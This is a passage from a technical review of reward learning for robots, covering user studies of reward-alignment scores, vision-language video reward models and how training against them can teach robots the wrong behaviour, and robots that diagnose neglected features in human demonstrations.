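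The person also has to rank a varied set of motions, since the score can't reveal errors in situations that none of the motions include. In one simple grid world, scores based on 12 motions correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, but a robot arm may need more than 12. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, an accuracy of 97.6% would correspond to a score of about 0.95, but the robot still moved the spoon behind the person's head. A ranked set of ordinary feeding motions probably wouldn't include that mistake.

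### Whether the score and a plot help people choose

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with eleven reinforcement learning practitioners in that grid world, which has 16 squares, with food and water in the corners. The agent must avoid hunger, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 motions, with video clips, and chose which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better.

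Every participant chose between reward functions with the functions alone, with the score added, and with both the score and a plot. The plot showed the expert's ranking of the motions beside the reward function's ranking. A line joined each motion's two positions, so crossed lines marked disagreements. Muslimani and colleagues counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task.

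| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, score and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The score significantly improved accuracy and reduced workload, with or without the plot. On average, participants took about half as long with the score as with the reward functions alone, but this difference was not significant. These times also exclude the time needed to produce the ranking.

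The plot raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which is about one choice with eleven people and four rounds. Accuracy was already near its maximum with the score alone, since participants could do well just by picking the reward with the higher score.

Even so, 73% liked the version with the plot best. One participant said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Two participants liked the score alone least because it gave too little detail. The plot may have helped people understand the rewards in a way this task did not measure. Asking them to predict an agent's behaviour, as Gu and colleagues did, could have tested this.

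The results may not carry over to a person checking a robot arm at home. The participants were specialists, and the reward was a weighted sum of a few simple variables. The expert's ranking came from the task's performance measure, so it was perfectly consistent. A real user ranking the arm's motions by watching them might change their mind or miss a small difference in how close the cup came to the laptop.

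Muslimani and colleagues used a harder task, Lunar Lander, in the 2026 study mentioned earlier. Six of the participants saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other participants' rewards. These six also reported a 30% lower workload, but they adjusted their weights 44 times on average, only slightly less often than the others. The difference in landings was significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

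Because tuning by hand was still laborious, they also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score. In three simulated tasks, including a reaching arm, these models did at least as well as models trained with the usual loss for learning from preferences. A high score on the training pairs is then no longer an independent check, so a tester would need new pairs, preferably with motions unlike those in training.

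## 2024–2026: reward models that judge robot video

Most of the reward functions described so far need numbers that describe the scene, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the laptop. From 2024, researchers increasingly used large neural networks that work directly from camera images. These models take a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "Put the cup on the desk", and typically return a score for each frame. One model can score many tasks on many robots, so nobody has to choose features or teach weights for each task. But the model has no short list of weights that a person can read, and its standard for a good motion comes from its training data rather than the user.

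In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three of these models with human judges. The models often gave high scores to motions that people would reject, and their scores matched human judgments less closely as the tasks became harder.

### Three ways to score a video

The usual training signal is progress. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the labels of an eight-frame video rise from 0.125 to 1. These labels are easy to produce, but they measure only elapsed time, so they still rise if the demonstrator carries a cup over a laptop in frames 4 and 5.

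Each model that Tian and colleagues tested represents a different approach:

- **ReWiND** trains a network on successful videos and on artificial failures made from them, for example by playing part of a video backwards.
- **GVL** needs no robot training. It shows video frames to a general-purpose vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and asks how far the task has progressed in each one. Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 and asked it to analyse the frames before scoring them.
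- **Dopamine** fine-tunes a vision-language model on progress labels that a program generates automatically.

For ReWiND, Tian and colleagues give the training loss as the average over videos of

Σ_t [(r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)²]

Here r_t is the score for frame t of the successful video, and r_t⁻ is the score for frame t of the artificial failure. In a successful four-frame video, the second frame should score 0.5. A score of 0.6 adds 0.01 to the loss, but the same score for a frame of the artificial failure adds 0.36. The network therefore learns to give low scores when progress is undone. The training videos show no spills or collisions, because every frame comes from a success.

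### Agreement with human rankings

Researchers often test video reward models with value-order correlation, which measures how consistently a model's scores rise over time in successful videos. A model that returned the frame number would get a perfect result. Tian and colleagues therefore used human judgements from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot control policies. A person chooses a task, several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions, and the person scores each attempt from 0 to 100.

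Tian and colleagues added up the reward model's frame scores for each attempt and counted how often these totals put two attempts in the same order as the person's scores. This is the pairwise win rate described earlier, with a person's scores in place of the true reward. Random guessing would give 0.5.

The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low-to-mid 0.6 range for turning objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The weakest model was therefore barely better than chance on tool use.

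Some of the disagreement could come from adding up the scores. For example, an attempt that makes quick progress and then knocks the plate off the table might get frame scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, while a slower, successful attempt gets 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The failed attempt has the higher total, 2.3 to 2.0, even though its last score is suitably low. Someone has to look at how the frame scores change during the video to find out whether the scores themselves are wrong.

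### What a reward curve shows

A reward curve plots the score of each frame over time. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

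Comparing the reward curve with the video shows that the score doesn't fall when the spill happens. A single total could not show whether the model failed to detect the spill or penalised it too lightly. Videos of failed attempts are the most useful for this check, because even a model that only tracks elapsed time produces a rising curve for a successful attempt.

Unlike a map of a feature-based reward, a curve covers only what happened in the video. The inspector also has to recognise the mistake without the model's help. This is easy when nuts land on the table, but harder when a cup passes slightly too close to a laptop.

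### What failure data adds

Tian and colleagues argue that the models are too optimistic because their training data contains too few real failures. They tested this with GVL, which can take examples in its prompt and needs no retraining. They gave it three increasingly detailed kinds of example:

1. Written descriptions of common failures in the task.
2. The descriptions together with images from real failed attempts.
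3. The descriptions and images together with a score for each frame of a failed attempt.

Written descriptions made little difference. Adding the images improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are usually obvious. The gain for pouring and tool use, about 10%, came from the frame scores. In one video, the robot dropped a wiper at frame 20, and GVL's curve fell sharply only when its prompt included frame scores.

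Tian and colleagues got those frame scores from GVL, not from people. They ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of scores whose totals matched the person's preference. They then used the worse attempt's scores as the example. The examples came from the tasks being tested, so the gains may be smaller for a task that nobody has yet seen fail.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used failures on a much larger scale. Its training set has over a million videos from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts without progress labels. Labelling every frame of a failure is difficult because progress can rise and fall several times. Robometer also learns to judge which of two videos does the task better, so it can train on a failed attempt without these labels if the attempt is paired with a successful one.

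Some comparisons use rewound videos, and others use a video of a different task, which gets a progress label of 0 throughout. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

Liang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test the effect of each addition on videos from six new scenes. When there are no ties, tau equals the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and a value of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

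| Training signal | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Mean score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress labels, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Kendall's tau doubled while value-order correlation hardly changed, so a test on successful videos alone would not have shown the improvement. On the same videos, tau was 0.45 for a newer version of Dopamine and 0.19 for GVL with GPT-5 mini. The Dopamine model normally also receives a picture of the goal, but it did not in this test.

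Robometer's curves also track some failures. In one example, its score rises as the robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and falls sharply when the robot drops the marker. But the model misses other failures. On 100 recordings of a Franka arm, it detected failures with an average F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. For towel folding, the F1 was only 0.58.

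### Scoring the finished attempt

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models that give a single score at the end of an attempt, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They made artificial failures by cutting successful videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf.

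RoboReward tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores a person had checked. The larger of its own two models had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906. Even the best model had an error of 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot. These results date from January 2026, and newer general-purpose models may do better. Two months later, Liang and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.47 for the larger RoboReward model, 0.50 for the smaller one and 0.64 for Robometer.

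Training on artificial failures reduced the smaller model's overall error from 1.450 to 0.845. On attempts from RoboArena, where the failures are real, the error barely changed, from 0.797 without the artificial failures to 0.806 with them. This fits Tian and colleagues' argument that artificial failures are a poor substitute for real ones. But the model had also trained on real failures from RoboArena, which may have left little for the artificial ones to add.

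### Other explanations for the errors

Tian and colleagues argue that internet material showing accidents seldom shows which robot motions people would penalise. They are answering the objection that vision-language models have already seen plenty of this material.

The models might also lack information that only other sensors could provide, such as force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same failures accurately without it. Their argument is convincing for a spill in full view, but less so for a weak grasp. Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may miss such problems until they become visible.

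Another suggestion is to estimate each score's uncertainty instead of collecting failures. Tian and colleagues answer that successful videos can't show how often a model gives a failure a high score. A model that gives 100 successes a score of 0.9 with high confidence might give a spill the same score with the same confidence.

Engineers could instead write rewards as rules that a program can check. For the rule "keep the cup at least 20 cm from the laptop", the program can find the smallest distance in centimetres between the cup and the laptop along the path and subtract 20, so a closest approach of 25 cm gives +5 and one of 15 cm gives −5. Tian and colleagues agree that such rules are easier to debug and need less data, but point out that they have been hard to write for every situation a robot may meet. They expect rules and learned rewards to complement each other.

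AI coding agents can now write some of these checks. In *ENPIRE* by Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), agents wrote programs to decide whether a robot had completed a task. For inserting a pin into a hole, the program used visual alignment, the height of the robot's hand and an estimate of force. The agents worked from a few minutes of recordings, which still had to include failures as well as successes. The programs did not judge whether a user would like the way the robot moved.

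### Adapting a visual reward to one user

Some preferences are too personal for a general model to predict. For example, a user may want the arm to lift a cup by its handle so that the gripper never touches the inside. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes RAPL, a method that adapts a visual reward to one user with only 20 rankings.

The user ranks videos in groups of three. RAPL uses the rankings to adjust the part of the network that turns images into features. If the user ranks video i first, j second and k third, then i and j should end up closer together than i and k. Training increases

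P = exp(−d_ij) / (exp(−d_ij) + exp(−d_ik))

where d_ij is the distance between the features of videos i and j. With distances of 1 and 3, P is 88%. The reward for a new motion then depends on how closely its frames match those of a video the user liked.

In a simulated pushing task, the user wanted the robot to keep an object out of a forbidden zone. A reward based on progress gave high scores to motions through the zone because they brought the object closer to the goal. RAPL's reward curve stayed low for those motions and rose for the ones the user preferred.

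The researchers then used a physical Franka arm that had already learned each task in several styles. RAPL learned a reward from the 20 rankings and used it to generate 200 more. The researchers adjusted the robot's policy with those 200 rankings, and the user judged the result in 15 arrangements of each scene. The table gives the share of attempts that matched the user's preference, with standard reward learning and 100 hand-made rankings for comparison.

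| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Standard, 20 rankings | Standard, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hold a bag of crisps by its edges | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

RAPL clearly outperformed standard reward learning with the same 20 rankings. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so we can't tell from the table whether RAPL was better than 100 hand-made rankings for the cup. The experiments predate Robometer and RoboReward, and it's unclear whether RAPL would outperform fine-tuning one of those models.

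### What happens when a robot trains against the score

Tien and colleagues had already shown in arm tasks that an accurate reward can be a poor target for training, but early results with video reward models were more encouraging. Lee and colleagues used their larger model to train a physical arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel, and its success rate rose from 5% to 50%. With success labels from a person, it rose to 75%. In a different task, Liang and colleagues raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. They found that RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object.

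Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer has a similar weakness. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer. The simulator recorded which drawers moved, but the reward models received only images and the instruction. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and Luo and colleagues evaluated the resulting policies from 512 starting conditions. They also tested some of the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each type of training.

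The table shows how often the robot succeeded and how often it failed by opening the upper drawer instead.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
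| The simulator's record of task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with either reward model increased both success and wrong-drawer failures. Training on the simulator's record increased success but barely changed wrong-drawer failures. On the physical arm, Robometer led to 14.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than the simulator's record did. The 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but the effect is in the same direction as in simulation.

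A developer who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked. Robometer also looked accurate overall, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this problem because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

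Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its original behaviour:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

The number k sets how strongly training favours high rewards. When k is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average for all attempts was 0.32, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. The following calculation uses k = 2 and gives every attempt the average score for its type.

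| Outcome | Before | Average score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both replace the low-scoring failures. A reward can therefore rank the three outcomes correctly and still train the robot to open the wrong drawer more often.

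### Predicting and preventing the problem

The same reasoning provides a check before training. The developer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than a training run.

The check gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube beside a similar decoy. They predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong-cube stacks in only one of three arrangements. Such stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. All nine studies used either the drawer or the stacking task, so the check may be less reliable on other tasks. The developer also has to know which wrong outcome to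 look for.

To fix this, Luo and colleagues change the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, then renders the images again and scores them. The upper drawer starts partly open and stays that way in the new images, so pulling it out no longer looks like progress. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures stayed at about 16% in simulation, while success rose to 31%. On the physical arm, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

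The repair could also hide damage from Robometer. If a cup-carrying robot knocks over a vase that its instruction doesn't mention, the system would put the vase upright before scoring the attempt. This kind of repair would need a separate penalty for side effects.

### Human judgement among other checks

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and compares how easily each provides a judgement and how much a high score reveals about the task.

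| Source of the judgement | Cost and speed | What a good score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Slow and expensive | The person's understanding of the task and consistency |
| A written rule | Cheap once the robot can measure the necessary quantities | Whether the rule and measurements represent the task |
| A learned model | Cheap, and can score every frame | Whether the model works on videos unlike its training data |
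| The robot's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Almost free | Whether behaviour that seems familiar to the robot is also correct |

Wan and colleagues found that judgements that take less effort to collect generally provide weaker evidence about the task. Human judgement is the closest to what people want, so researchers use it to train and test methods that take less effort. In reward sketching, for example, a person watches a robot video and draws a curve from 0 to 1 to show the robot's progress. Researchers train a model on a small set of these curves and use it to score many more videos. An inspector could also place a person's curve beside the model's to see where they differ.

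Human judges also make mistakes, but Wan and colleagues point out that researchers rarely report how often. They recommend measuring how often two people agree, and counting wrongly approved failures separately from wrongly rejected successes. A robot that trains on videos the model has approved will copy the failures among them, whereas rejecting a success only wastes data.

Wan and colleagues suggest a further test for a reward model used in training. The developer scores the robot before and after training, using both that reward model and a panel of other models. If the training model's score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.06, only a fifth of the improvement shows up in the panel's scores.

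This test could fail if two reward models make the same mistake. Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so after training on one of them, a panel containing the other could have confirmed a false improvement. A person watching the videos could have seen which drawer opened. Luo and colleagues suggest using human labels for the check before training on a physical robot, where no simulator can record the outcome.

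## 2026: robots that diagnose what they were not taught and ask about it

A person can find a mistake in a rollout, a reward map or a reward curve only if they know roughly what to look for. In 2026, Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu had the robot do part of this work. It examines a person's demonstrations for signs that a feature received too little attention, then asks about that feature by name. The first version, from May, asks for new demonstrations, while the second, from October, asks the person to compare pairs of motions.

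### Why indifference and inattention look alike

As mentioned earlier, demonstrations in which the distance from the laptop varies widely could come from a user who doesn't care about the laptop or from one who was concentrating on the cup. A single rationality parameter describes the second user badly, because they are reliable about one feature and careless about another. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own rationality parameter:

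P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Here βᵢ measures how reliably the demonstrations follow the person's preference about feature i. The table shows four invented users choosing between two paths that are identical except that their laptop clearance differs by 1.

| User | Laptop weight θ | Laptop rationality β | βθ | Chance of taking the farther path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
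| Indifferent | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares a lot, pays no attention | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares a lot, pays some attention | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Cares a little, pays close attention | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

As with a single β, only the product of β and θ affects behaviour. The first two users therefore give the same kind of demonstrations, and so do the last two, however many the robot collects. A feature can also have a low β when nobody is distracted, for example because the motion is physically difficult or because the laptop stood where the arm rarely had to avoid it.

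The problem is an instance of a more general one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns rewards into actions. A user who carries the cup close to the laptop might want it there, or might want it far away and always choose the worst path. Watching the user in more scenes can't show which explanation is right, and neither can preferring the simpler one, because the second explanation reverses both the reward and the way of choosing, and is about as simple as the first. The robot needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour.

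One possible assumption is that the reward is already known. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) made this assumption in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* to infer what simulated drivers overlook. In one scene, the best route avoids two patches of ice. A driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice crosses one patch, and one with a strong tendency crosses both. Ordinary IRL assumes that the driver has taken the ice into account, so it may explain a route across the ice with the wrong reward.

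Some kinds of inattention were hard to detect even when the reward was known. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually took them into account. The problem is harder for a household robot, because both the user's reward and their attention are unknown.

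### Finding the features that received too little attention

Merker and colleagues start from the idea that people who attend to a feature tend to produce similar values of it each time. The robot calculates the variance of each feature across the n demonstrations:

σᵢ² = Σⱼ [φᵢ(τⱼ) − average of φᵢ]² / (n − 1)

For example, five demonstrations might have laptop clearances of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and uprightness values of 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89. The variance is 0.075 for clearance and 0.00025 for uprightness.

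Some features vary more than others even when people attend to them, so instead of comparing these two numbers directly, the robot compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for people who attend to the feature and one for people who don't. Merker and colleagues built these distributions by simulating people who attended to each possible combination of features. With four features there are 16 combinations, and each feature is in eight of them. They generated 20 demonstrations for each combination, drew samples of ten, and recorded the variance of every feature in 500 such samples.

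For every set of features that the person might have neglected, the robot then multiplies the likelihoods of the observed variances together and by the set's prior probability. In the example, suppose the clearance variance has a likelihood of 0.6 if the person neglected the laptop and 0.1 if they didn't. Suppose also that the uprightness variance has a likelihood of 0.2 if they neglected uprightness and 0.8 if they didn't, and that all four sets have the same prior probability.

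| Features the person neglected | Clearance likelihood | Uprightness likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 11% |
| Laptop | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 69% |
| Uprightness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 17% |

The robot chooses the most probable set, which here contains only the laptop.

The robot would also see high variance from a user who doesn't care, so it needs another way to avoid asking about every irrelevant object on the desk. Merker and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.2 to remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This also keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of possible sets of features doubles with each one added, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight.

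The language model supplies the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for, but only about typical people. It was prompted to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable result, and to remove it when in doubt. The robot would therefore probably never ask a user about an unusual preference, such as keeping the cup away from an apple.

The variance test has other limits. It treats the features as varying independently, although moving the arm away from a laptop often brings it closer to something else. It also assumes that a person attends to a feature either throughout the session or not at all. And low variance can have causes other than attention. If the laptop was in the same far corner in every demonstration, the arm's distance from it might hardly have varied, and the robot could conclude that the user had taught this feature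 well.

### Asking for new demonstrations

After choosing a set of features, the robot explains that it is uncertain how to handle them and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. This method uses an explanation in words to get clearer demonstrations, whereas Hwang and colleagues used demonstrations to clarify vague instructions.

The robot then learns one set of reward weights from all the demonstrations, but assumes a different pattern of attention before and after the explanation:

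| Feature | β in the initial demonstrations | β in the new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified, according to the robot | Low | High |
| All others | High | Low |

It uses maximum-entropy IRL to choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable under these values. To see how much this can matter, suppose every demonstration takes one of two paths, which differ only in laptop clearance, by 1. Five of the ten initial demonstrations take the path farther from the laptop. After the explanation, four out of five do.

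With β = 1 throughout, the robot sees the farther path in nine of 15 demonstrations (60%) and estimates a laptop weight of about 0.41. If it sets the laptop's β to 0 for the initial demonstrations, only the new ones count towards this weight. Of these, 80% take the farther path, so the estimate rises to about 1.39. Reweighting also protects the other features, so if the user tilts the cup in a new demonstration because they're concentrating on the laptop, the weight on uprightness hardly changes.

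The same reasoning helps to separate indifference from inattention. If the user's new paths were still evenly divided between near the laptop and far from it, the robot could no longer attribute the split to inattention and would estimate a weight of about 0. This assumes that a user who doesn't care will still choose paths at random after being asked to focus on the laptop, but they might instead guess that the robot should avoid it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

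In simulation, they compared this method with requests for demonstrations of randomly chosen features. The simulated people gave ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones. The method recovered the reward better in all four cases with one underspecified feature. It also did better with two, by an amount that depended on which two. With four irrelevant objects added to the scene, it did at least as well as the random requests in every case.

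These simulations were favourable to the diagnosis because the simulated people who gave the initial demonstrations followed the same model as those used for the reference distributions, with a β that was either high or exactly zero. The simulations were pessimistic about new demonstrations, in which the simulated people ignored every other feature, whereas a real person would probably still try to keep the coffee in the cup.

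### Explanations compared with rollouts

Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations in the study mentioned earlier, in which twelve people taught a physical Franka arm an assigned goal with four features. In one task the underspecified feature was distance from a person, and in the other it was distance from the laptop. Everyone gave three new demonstrations per task in each of three conditions:

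- In the **unguided** condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without giving any other information.
- In the **rollout** condition, the arm first performed a motion using the reward it had learned.
- In the **explanation** condition, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

An experimenter read the robot's words aloud. The explanation always named the right feature, and the robot learned its reward from the same initial demonstrations for every participant. The study therefore tested how people respond to a correct diagnosis, but not whether the robot could diagnose a real person's teaching.

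The published conference version by Merker and colleagues also shows which features participants said they had emphasised. Each condition has 24 reports, one for each participant on each task.

| Condition | Change in normalised reward | Emphasised only the underspecified feature | Emphasised it and others | Emphasised only others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
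| Explanation | +0.021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The reward improved significantly more with explanations than in either of the other conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. But the improvement was small, about 2% of the range of true rewards available.

After watching a rollout, participants missed the underspecified feature altogether in nine of the 24 cases, compared with four when they had no guidance. This may be because the experimenters had told them to focus on whatever the robot seemed not to understand. An unguided participant could try to show everything, but someone who had just watched a rollout had to guess what was wrong from a single motion, and a path that passes near the laptop may also be too high or bring the mug close to a person.

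### How much of the benefit came from the explanation

The main comparison favoured explanations partly because the robot reweighted the demonstrations only in the explanation condition. Merker and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the robot can't assume people attended to a feature unless it has told them to. But the conditions therefore differed in how the robot learned as well as in what people heard.

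Without reweighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered normalised reward by 0.017, almost exactly as much as in the other two conditions, so more demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse in every condition. When the robot reweighted the demonstrations in every condition, the results still favoured explanations, but not significantly. The study gives no clear evidence that explanations made the demonstrations themselves more useful, though with only twelve participants it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

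A robot with a correct diagnosis could also discount the old demonstrations about the laptop without explaining anything. It needs an explanation only to justify the other half of the reweighting, which is trusting the new ones. These comparisons do not show how much each half contributed.

The explanations changed how people moved the arm. In the task about distance from a person, laptop clearance varied 3.4 times as much between participants as in the unguided condition, and uprightness varied 1.9 times as much. Participants seem to have paid less attention to the features the robot hadn't named, as the reweighting assumes.

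Their average distance from the named object barely changed, though. In the laptop task, the average feature value was 0.380 with an explanation, 0.378 without guidance and 0.360 after a rollout. This value also varied more between participants when they heard an explanation, probably because they interpreted it in two ways. Some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

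Explanations did not significantly reduce workload either. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 25.6 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 with rollouts. This isn't surprising, since participants guided the same arm through the same number of demonstrations each time. Explanations could still save effort if they reduce the number of demonstrations a person needs to give.

Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. One who liked rollouts found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to plan a motion from scratch. This is an advantage, although rollouts often led people to correct the wrong feature. A robot could combine rollouts and explanations by showing a motion and naming the feature it is uncertain about.

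### From a diagnosis to an informed prior

If the robot asks for more demonstrations, a person who has already had trouble showing the feature has to show it again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use preference queries instead, so the robot has to produce the motions.

The Bayesian baseline, like DemPref, uses the posterior from the demonstrations as the prior for the questions. If the person neglected the laptop in the demonstrations, this prior is misleading about the laptop, and the robot may use its first questions to correct it.

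The new method edits the prior before asking anything. It sorts the features into three groups, using the variance test and the language model from the earlier work. It then summarises the posterior as a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a spread for each weight, and changes each group separately:

| Feature group | Mean of the prior | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Same as after the demonstrations | Same as after the demonstrations |
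| Underspecified | 0 | None, so the prior is flat |
| Irrelevant to the task | 0 | High if the language model consistently judges the feature irrelevant |

The language model classifies each irrelevant feature ten times. The robot then multiplies its median confidence in the well-taught features (confidence is one divided by the variance) by the share of those ten answers that were "irrelevant".

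In an invented example, the true weights are 0.6 for uprightness, 0.6 for laptop distance and 0 for distance from an apple. The next table shows the robot's beliefs as a mean and standard deviation. Nine of the ten votes are that the apple is irrelevant.

| Feature | Belief after the demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Laptop distance | 0.05 ± 0.10 | Flat |
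| Apple distance | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.11 |

After the demonstrations, the robot rates a laptop weight of 0.05 as about 3.7 million times as plausible as the true value of 0.6. If a question compares two motions that differ only in laptop distance, one answer can at most double the plausibility of 0.6 relative to 0.05, so the robot would need at least 22 such answers before it rated the two values as equally plausible. With the informed prior, the two values start out equally plausible.

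The robot chooses each question by information gain, as in the earlier work on preference queries. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the laptop weight, so questions that would settle this weight have the highest information gain. The robot therefore doesn't need a separate rule for asking about the laptop.

### Comparison with the Bayesian baseline

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior in two simulated scenes. One was the familiar coffee-cup scene. In the other, an arm carried a pointed utensil under a rack and past a stove and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated people neglected one or two of the relevant features, which gave ten cases per scene.

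Averaged over all 20 cases, the informed prior led to 13.0% higher normalised reward than the Bayesian baseline after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated person had neglected both the distance to the person and where the utensil pointed. Most of the benefit came in the first ten questions, which is useful because few people will want to answer more.

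Unlike the baseline, the new method used the language model's judgement of which objects were irrelevant. Merker and colleagues therefore tested a version that used this judgement but otherwise kept the beliefs from the demonstrations. It did better than the baseline but worse than the full informed prior, so the language model's judgement accounts for some of the improvement, and removing the misleading beliefs about underspecified features accounts for much of the rest.

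Two other comparisons support this explanation. Summarising the posterior as an unedited Gaussian did worse than the baseline, so the improvement did not come from the simpler distribution. A robot that kept its original beliefs but asked specifically about the underspecified features also learned more slowly than one with the informed prior, because it had to overcome its earlier mistakes about those features.

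### Directing people's attention

A well-chosen question can still fail if the person doesn't notice the difference that matters. Xing (2026) analysed this problem mathematically in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. In its simplest form, the model uses the formula for preference queries but makes β depend on how much attention the person pays to each comparison. If two motions differ in reward by 0.3 and β = 1, people choose the better one 57% of the time. They also do so 57% of the time if the motions differ by 3 but the difference is hard to notice, so that β = 0.1. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the options are close and the second as hard because the difference is hidden, but a robot can't distinguish the two cases from the answers alone.

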